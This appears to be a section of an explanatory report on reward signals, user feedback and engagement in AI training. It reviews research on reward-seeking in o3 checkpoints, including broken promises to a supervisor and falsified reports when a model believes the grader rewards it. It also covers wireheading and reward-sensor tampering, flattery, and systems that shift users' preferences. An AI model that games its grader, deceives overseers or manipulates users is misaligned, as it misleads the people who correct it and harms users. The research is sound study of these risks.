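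In a policy gradient update, the reward is a number that multiplies a change to the weights, and the policy doesn't receive it as an input. The update strengthens whatever computation produced a rewarded output, whether or not that computation had anything to do with reward. Training a policy to maximise Tab presses therefore doesn't imply that it wants them or has any representation of them.

Turner made this argument in 2022, and *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a well-known example of his. A robot that earns reward for picking up rubbish may learn a rule such as "if the rubbish detector fires near the centre of view, run this grabbing routine". The rule reliably earns reward but doesn't refer to it.

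The farewell habit of Meta's model could be a rule of this kind. The model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. That would be a strange way to pursue heart reactions deliberately, and a simple tendency to say goodbye after certain kinds of message explains it at least as well.

The word "motivation" need not imply an inner goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses it only to predict which outputs a model will produce in which situations. In that account, a pattern of computation gains influence in training to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. A habit of saying goodbye and a deliberate attempt to get heart reactions from users could both gain influence this way.

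The difference would matter if, for example, Meta stopped counting hearts and the chatbot learned of this from a document. A chatbot with a habit of saying goodbye would keep doing so until further training removed the habit. One that pursued hearts because they earned reward would no longer have a reason to say goodbye, and might look for whatever Meta had started counting instead.

### Testing whether models pursue reward

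Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI built an experiment on this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. To measure this, they changed those beliefs and recorded how far the model's behaviour shifted to match.

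Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the alternative. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the style.

The grader's preferences must conflict with the users'. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model that switched style might have been trying to please its users. The team also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

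They tested the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four coding tests, perhaps because the original model already did. The method is therefore better at detecting a change between versions than at measuring how far a single version leans towards a party.

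The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when its preference conflicted with European law or with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted. The results changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

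A further test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete the assignment only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
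| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 for the late one. A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint, at 9 percent, was more honest than the early one under the same beliefs, but its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

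Training models to cheat on tests also made them more sensitive to the grader's preferences. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in another open model, Kimi K2.5. Learning to exploit one reward may therefore make a model more likely to pursue rewards in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

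Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the model or on how its developers trained it.

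These graders were programs that score code, not people pressing a heart or a Tab key. When users supply the reward, they are partly the grader, so pleasing the grader often means pleasing the user. This is not so where the log is a poor measure of what users want. A reward-seeking assistant that knew its company counted messages would try to get more messages, even from a user who had asked for a short answer. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to vary with context. A model might rely on simple habits for satisfying users in ordinary chat, yet reason about graders during tasks that resemble its training.

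### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that cause these changes. The framework is meant to give researchers a common way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

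One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A related post, *Physics of RL*, puts this forward as a hypothesis and illustrates it with a toy model. Suppose that some of an AI model's attempts at a task involve reasoning about reward and the rest don't. If *q* is the share that do, *S* their average reward and *L* the average reward of the rest, the overall average is *qS* + (1 − *q*)*L*. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of *q* is

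*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *L*).

This has the same form as the gradient for showing a code suggestion. Reward-seeking grows if it earns more reward than the alternative, but it grows very slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task by ordinary means, which raises *L*. If *L* reaches *S* early enough, reward-seeking stops growing while it is still rare.

Varied training can favour reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, over task-specific skills. If 1,000 training updates all concern one kind of task, the skills specific to that task get all 1,000. If the updates are split evenly across a hundred kinds of task, each set of specific skills gets only ten, but reward-seeking could benefit from all 1,000. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over.

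The argument depends on how well each trait carries over between tasks. Arithmetic and careful reading carry over too, and they help a model earn reward without considering the grader. Reward-seeking spreads only if it helps in ways these general skills don't, for example when the grader makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict.

An autocomplete model like Tab does one narrow job, and habits specific to that job may be enough to get nearly all the available reward. General chatbots handle many kinds of request, and developers score them with several reward models as well as users' reactions. A chatbot is therefore more likely to learn to work out what scores well, since doing so could raise its reward almost everywhere in training.

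## What is lost when feedback is treated as a separate preference

Suppose a chatbot recommends stretches for back pain, and the company later learns that the user did them and pressed thumbs-up. The company can treat the thumbs-up as evidence about what the user did, or as a separate preference, as if the user benefits from giving thumbs-ups and a good system should elicit more of them. Designers who add a term for ratings to a term for actions in the reward are treating it as a separate preference, usually without intending to.

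If the log contains only ratings, treating feedback as a separate preference makes little difference, because either way the company prefers the answer with more thumbs-ups. It matters when the company can also observe what users do, or when the system can change the ratings without changing what users do.

### Ratings after the action is known

In the running example, 40 percent of users follow a piece of advice. Of those who follow it, 30 percent press thumbs-up (*h*), compared with 5 percent of those who don't (*f*). If the company can't see what a user did, a thumbs-up raises the probability that the user followed the advice from 40 to 80 percent, and silence lowers it to 33 percent.

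Now suppose the company does see what the user did, and assume that the rating reflects only that action plus chance. Write *b* for user benefit, *a* for the action and *s* for the signal. Then

E[*b* | *a*, *s*] = E[*b* | *a*],

so the rating adds nothing to what the action already shows about benefit.

The economist Bengt Holmström reached a related result about employment contracts in 1979. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, any information that reduces uncertainty about what an agent did should be part of the agent's contract. By the same logic, a rating should be part of the reward when it reduces uncertainty about what the user did. This reason for including it no longer applies once the user's action is logged.

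A system that earns reward for ratings will keep seeking them anyway. Suppose the reward is 1 for a user who follows the advice plus 1 for a thumbs-up. The original answer earns an average of 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. Another version ends with a plea for a thumbs-up. The plea raises the thumbs-up rate to 0.50 among users who follow the advice (*h*) and to 0.15 among those who don't (*f*), but it distracts some people, so only 36 percent follow the advice. This version earns an average of 0.36 + 0.276 = 0.636. Training therefore favours the plea, although fewer people follow the advice.

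### Calling a rating evidence isn't enough

A company that treats ratings as evidence can still make this mistake if it misjudges how the ratings came about. With the plea, 27.6 percent of users press thumbs-up. If the company still assumes the old values of *h* and *f*, it will infer that 90 percent of users followed the advice.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this point. They consider an agent that doesn't know which outcomes are good and has to learn this from rewards. Their example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but could also tamper with its reward sensor to always read 1. Such a program can still have a reason to tamper even if it uses rewards only to learn what counts as a win.

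That hope fails if the program takes every reward at face value. Let *B*(*s* | *a*) be its probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) its probability that the sensor then shows reward *r*. Let *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) be its belief, after seeing that reward, that *u* is the true utility function. The value of an action is then

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*),

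summed over states, rewards and utility functions. A program that takes a reward of *r* at face value concludes that the state is worth *r*, so the formula reduces to the expected reward. The program will tamper with the sensor just as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the actions that the program may choose. Before acting, it compares the reward it expects the sensor to show with the reward it would expect from its current beliefs about which positions are wins. A sabotaged sensor will almost certainly show 1, while those beliefs give no such certainty, so the program may not sabotage it. Under this restriction, the value of an action becomes

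*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *C*(*u*) · *u*(*s*),

in which the reward no longer appears. The program still learns from each reward it receives, but it can't choose an action because it expects the resulting evidence to be flattering.

The thumbs-up example follows the same rule when the company's estimates of *h* and *f* are correct. The average of the 80 percent after a thumbs-up and the 33 percent after silence, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 40 percent. The company can therefore learn something by asking for a rating, but it can't expect asking to raise its estimate of how many people followed the advice.

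The proof covers a single decision, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to give an agent suitable starting beliefs. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* is more pessimistic about relying on the agent to learn what its reward means. It considers an idealised agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. Developers who want an agent to treat a rating as evidence therefore have to build that into the objective.

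### Counting one action twice

With a weight of 1 on the action and 1 on the rating, the average reward is

*p* + *f* + (*h* − *f*)*p* = *f* + 1.25*p*,

because *h* − *f* is 0.25. The action's effective weight is 1.25, although the company set it to 1. This assumes that the rating depends on the answer only through the action, and that *h* and *f* stay fixed.

If the reward contains nothing else, the extra weight is harmless, because multiplying every score by 1.25 doesn't change the ranking. But companies usually combine several goals in the reward. Suppose a more confident tone raises the share of people who follow the advice by 10 points and lowers the accuracy term in the reward by 0.11. This lowers the total reward by 0.01 at the intended weight, so training should discourage it, but raises the total by 0.015 at the effective weight.

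Each additional signal of the same action makes this worse. A thumbs-up, a heart and a thank-you message, each with a gap of 0.25, bring the action's weight to 1.75. The weight also varies between people, from 1.05 for a reserved user with a gap of 0.05 to 1.60 for an expressive user with a gap of 0.60.

A company that knows the size of the gap can correct for it. When the gap is 0.25, a weight of 0.75 on the action and 1 on the rating gives the action an effective weight of 1. This correction works only while the gap stays the same. The request for thumbs-ups widened the gap to 0.35, which would raise the effective weight to 1.1.

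### When a rating deserves its own term

These losses occur only if a rating measures just the action, which is often not the case. Two people may do the same stretches even though one enjoyed the explanation and the other found it patronising. Someone may buy a product a chatbot recommended and regret it a week later. The Google survey described earlier found differences of this kind among viewers. A later rating can record enjoyment or regret that the action doesn't show, including the regret of people who acted against their own wishes.

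In a recent field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 3,160 people to hold at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot that covertly argued against some users' opinion on one economic policy. Those users sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the platform about as much, but they rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each of these differences was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. A company that looked only at usage would have missed them. The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of usage data, though, because the payment gave people who disliked the chatbot a reason to continue.

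In such cases the rating should have a term of its own, but as evidence of the user's experience, not because pressing a button is good for anyone. One way to avoid double counting is to reward only the part of the rating that the action doesn't predict:

*s* − *f* − (*h* − *f*)*a*,

where *a* is 1 if the user followed the advice and 0 if not. This averages zero if the rating only measures the action, and is positive if people enjoyed the answer more than usual. Unfortunately, flattery has the same effect. The flattering answer in the earlier example raised the thumbs-up rate by 0.11 without changing what anyone did, and that whole amount would show up here. The remainder shows that the rating contains something besides the action, but not whether users would endorse it on reflection.

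Developers can test for this by comparing users who took the same action. If those who gave a thumbs-up also judge the advice more favourably a month later, when they have had time to consider it, the rating adds information beyond the action. Regressing the later judgement on both action and rating then suggests how much weight to give each. However, a rating can look more informative than it is if the action is recorded crudely. If the log shows only that someone did the stretches, the thumbs-up may just distinguish users who did them daily from those who tried them once.

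Testing whether people want to give ratings for the sake of giving them requires a different experiment, such as hiding the rating buttons from a random half of users while giving everyone the same answers. If they do, the users without buttons should report being worse off. The difference is probably slight for most people, though someone with a complaint may value a place to make it.

### When the system changes the judge

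Treating ratings as wants also makes it harder to judge the system independently. What people want changes over time, and the system may cause some of that change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework for this problem, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set Θ of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ covers anything in a person that affects how they judge the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the transition rule

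*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state together. The system's actions can therefore change the standard by which the person judges them.

Each reward function can evaluate any event, even one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. This reflects how people have views about what should happen to them when they are drunk, grieving or under someone's influence. To define the best policy, developers have to choose which reward function to use at each step.

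In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Showing them to him turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state.

*Real-time reward* scores each step by Bob's judgement at that moment. It produces these totals:

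| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, because the gain recurs at every later step and outweighs the one-time initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person gives a higher long-run average reward than the original ever could, changing the person is optimal over a long enough period.

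Recommender systems that maximise total clicks come close to this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Making the system consider only the next step would protect Bob, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later reduces users' trust.

Real-time reward gets Bob's case right only if the scores of his two selves are on a common scale. If they are, and the converted Bob really is that content, perhaps the system has done him a favour. But the natural Bob could block the conversion by reporting −1,000 instead of −100, and the converted Bob could respond with a higher number of his own. Carroll and colleagues see no way to settle the disagreement from the scores alone.

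### Freezing the original preferences

One solution is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. A reward model that is trained once and never updated does roughly this. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone, which is what most people would want.

However, if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company recorded his preferences, the best policy under those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest by chance, the system would try to draw him back, because it would still be scored by his original reward function. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodic retraining may not help, since a user the system has kept in one state will express the same preferences again. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user likes to hear while he still endorses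 unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that serves a person's frozen preferences can still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate that life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and to remain one, even though his later self scores every step at −10.

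### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. They assumed that the designers knew all of a person's reward functions and how they change, which no company knows.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
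| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Can't help people develop better preferences, and still makes the poet miserable |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
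| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Every objective either rewards some undesirable influence or is so restrictive that it often rules out useful help. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is closest to final reward, because the user gives it after reading the answer, and so after any persuasion. Carroll and colleagues put standard training on human comparisons in the same category and suggest this helps explain flattery.

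ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows influence only when all of a person's possible selves would accept it. It would prevent an AI from influencing Bob, but it would also prevent an AI trainer from nudging Diana to exercise when she is tired. Diana doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of them, and wants them even for the times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories, so no formula that uses only the scores can give the intuitive answer in both cases.

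The framework counts a policy as influential whenever it changes how a person's judgements develop, compared with doing nothing. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects that earn no reward. The framework also counts changes that are hardly changes of preference, such as a person losing interest in food after a meal, if the method for learning rewards can't distinguish them from real changes of preference.

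Later work focuses on which changes a system should respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's answers to moral questions can shift over time. A system should perhaps ignore a shift if it reflects less careful thought, but if people are working out what they think by making the decisions, their later answers are the better guide. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist at several levels and change through contact with AI, so satisfying the preferences a person has at one moment can misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

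### How easily can chatbots change people?

Bob converts after a single exposure, so how worrying the example is depends on how closely real users resemble him. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested chatbots against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The chatbots argued for positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The chatbots' conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and moved participants about 14 points, compared with 8 points for elite competitive debaters.

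The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the chatbots made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

Persuasion also changed what people did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and talking to a chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Participants' ratings did little to reveal false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

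Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

Velez and colleagues measured persuasion in more ordinary use. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

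Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, within the margin of error. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points and the scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert version raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this doesn't explain the whole difference in persuasion between the covert and open versions. Among participants who saw the arguments, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings saw the arguments more than twice as often as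 those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Suppose that in the conspiracy example, each exposure converts only some of the remaining unconverted users, who stay converted as long as the exposure continues. By a rough calculation, always showing conspiracy theories beats never showing them from the tenth step if each exposure converts 21 percent of those users, but only after about 190 steps if it converts 1 percent. A shift in average opinion isn't the same as a conversion rate, but when influence is weak, it clearly takes a much longer horizon for always showing conspiracy theories to become the better policy.

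Users' preferences may also discourage open persuasion. Velez and colleagues generated replies to the same messages under the covert and the open instructions, then scored them with a public reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A chatbot trained on approval would therefore probably learn not to lecture its users about basic income, unless lecturing earned it reward some other way.

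Neither experiment trained a chatbot on user feedback. In both, researchers told the chatbot which opinion to change. Feedback training instead reinforces whatever influence raises the reward, such as making users more trusting or more pleased with themselves, and almost any conversation can do that. To earn a thumbs-up, the change only has to last until the user presses the button, not ten months.

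## When what users do differs from what they want

A system can learn the wrong lesson from its users without changing them. People already do things they would rather not do, and even a perfect log of their actions includes those things. Even if *h* were 1 and *f* were 0 in the earlier thumbs-up formula, the company could still misjudge what helps its users.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party where a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping that someone will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been kind. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model wants to help its users but can see only what they do.

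### A user with two selves

In the model, a user watches items such as videos one after another. The *impulsive self* reacts only to the current item and, with probability *p*, makes the user go on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".

If the item doesn't hook the impulsive self, the *deliberate self* decides whether to continue. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that the impulsive self tends to prolong the visit.

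Let *v* be the average value of an item while the deliberate self still wants more, and *W* the value of spending that time elsewhere. The wanted part of a visit lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net gain of *v* − *W*. The unwanted part lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each with a loss of *W*. So

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

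If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly stopped using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

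Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If *p* stays at 0 and the platform raises *q* to 0.8 by finding content that people want more of, sessions again reach five items, but the benefit is 10 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

Some moreishness can help, because gripping content is often worth more to the deliberate self too. If *v* rises with moreishness as 3 + 2*p*, the benefit peaks at 5 when *p* is 0.5. Session length keeps rising until *p* is about 0.88, by which point the benefit has fallen back to zero.

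Engagement can also be misleading without any impulsive behaviour, when content takes longer than it needs to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over five messages would have the same effect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value.

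Counting how many people keep coming back can reveal problems that session length doesn't show. If we add a second user who is the same except that their time is worth 2 elsewhere, each user watches two items at *p* = 0. At *p* = 0.75, the first watches five items but gets a quarter of the original benefit, and the second has quit. Total viewing has still risen from four items to five.

This may help explain the result from the Chai app, where the reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. But returning isn't always a deliberate choice either. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a video embedded in another site can draw people in before they decide to watch anything. Their model also leaves out habits that build up over time.

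### Training the algorithm by leaving

Users in that model take the content as given. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it would take for them to steer the algorithm instead. In his main example, someone opens a music app while working and wants calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The deliberate self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to listen.

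Suppose this user listens for twenty minutes when the app plays the singer's songs and for ten when it plays calm music. The app maximises listening time. At first it can't distinguish a user who wants calm music from the many who would rather hear the singer, so it updates its estimate of what this user wants based on which recommendations they accept.

Shirali treats this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds as well as possible. Earlier work mostly made the platform the leader. Shirali instead makes the users the leader, assuming that the algorithm has enough data to learn how they behave and adapt to it.

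Even if the app finds out what the user wants, it will keep recommending the singer as long as the user accepts every recommendation, because it gets twenty minutes from the singer and only ten from calm music. This changes only if the user accepts the singer less than half the time, which brings the singer's average below ten minutes.

Refusing has an immediate cost, because the user gives up music they would have enjoyed. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the deliberate self and the singer 8, and one refusal is enough to reveal the user's preference. A user who refuses gets nothing now and 10 in every later round, while one who accepts gets 8 every time. If the user values each round at *γ* times the one before, refusing pays when

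10*γ*/(1 − *γ*) > 8/(1 − *γ*),

or when *γ* is above 0.8. Shirali converts this into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly how many rounds ahead the user takes into account. If *r*<sub>b</sub> is the value of the better option and *r*<sub>a</sub> the value of the tempting one, the horizon must be longer than

*r*<sub>b</sub>/(*r*<sub>b</sub> − *r*<sub>a</sub>) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 rounds.

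A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, so the app steers the user instead. To steer the app, the user needs a horizon of two rounds if the singer is worth 5, but ten rounds if the singer is worth 9. The user therefore needs the most foresight when the singer is almost as good as the better option, which is also when accepting the singer loses the least value per round.

Other users' choices also affect what the app recommends. If enough people want calm music while working and turn down the singer, the app will recommend calm music from the start, without anyone needing foresight.

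Steering is easier when the user can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as pressing a button to show disinterest. The user can press it and still accept the singer just under half the time, and so get some value from the first round. If the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1 from that value, the round is worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3, and the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. If pressing it took almost no effort, the horizon would be about 3.

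Few people use such buttons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. On most of them, no more than a few percent of users adjusted their recommendations in any way besides choosing whom to follow. One platform increased participation up to tenfold by making its controls more prominent. Some people also report posts to suppress content they oppose, so platforms can't take every report at face value.

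Shirali extends the argument to chatbots that charge by use. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer and has to leave early to show this. A therapy chatbot may keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

Steering a real system is probably harder than the model implies. The model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them, that the algorithm knows users' strategies, and that users never start on impulse. Someone in distress, for example, may not be able to judge whether a reassuring conversation is helping.

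### What Twitter's users said they wanted

These models show how what users do can differ from what they want, but not how often this happens. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Its algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying to a tweet or spending two minutes on it.

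The researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from people's choices about whom to follow.

Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side. Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 sets of ratings.

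The averages come from the supplement to an earlier version of Milli and colleagues' paper. Emotion ratings run from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and answers about wanting to see similar tweets run from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

| | Newest first | Engagement ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
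| Anger felt by the reader | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to the opposing side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, all topics | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, politics only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Some people may want to read angry tweets, so the increase in anger doesn't show that the algorithm went against users' wishes. The last two rows are better evidence. Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first list. Both differences are small, and participants said they wanted most of the tweets in either list. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but this audit found that it barely increased how much they wanted what they saw.

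Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new lists contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility between political sides than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

But the list became less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. It was also less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other side, so people who got what they asked for might hear less disagreement.

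Milli and colleagues contrast this with Facebook data from Agan and colleagues, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to content from their own racial or religious group. People may therefore favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, and asking them to reflect won't necessarily change that.

One variation avoided the problem by putting tweets without political hostility first among those the reader had scored equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers' values affect the order only where the reader has expressed no preference.

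The re-ranking was an exploratory analysis of a small pool, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured their feeds at only a few moments. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X and called engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values that people say they hold.

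### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do, over *stated preferences*, which people report, because what people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think the questioner wants. In the Twitter audit, a participant who enjoys political fights might not have admitted it to a researcher.

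Answers also depend on the wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often get significantly different results depending on whether they ask if a post makes the user angry or if it would make people angry. On five-point scales, it is hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5. As in the Google survey described earlier, few people answer, so platforms have to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and the actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4 percent of the variation in answers.

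Asking users at greater length what they want doesn't necessarily help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed 40 percent of the time and a standard feed 38 percent of the time. The interviews produced stronger reactions, both positive and negative, so they may have helped some people considerably and others not at all.

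Some apparent conflicts between what users say and what they do may come from how researchers measure them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among types of content to show what they wanted in their feeds. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it at most one coin. But a person who wants a little celebrity gossip and clicks on one such post out of eight is behaving fairly consistently.

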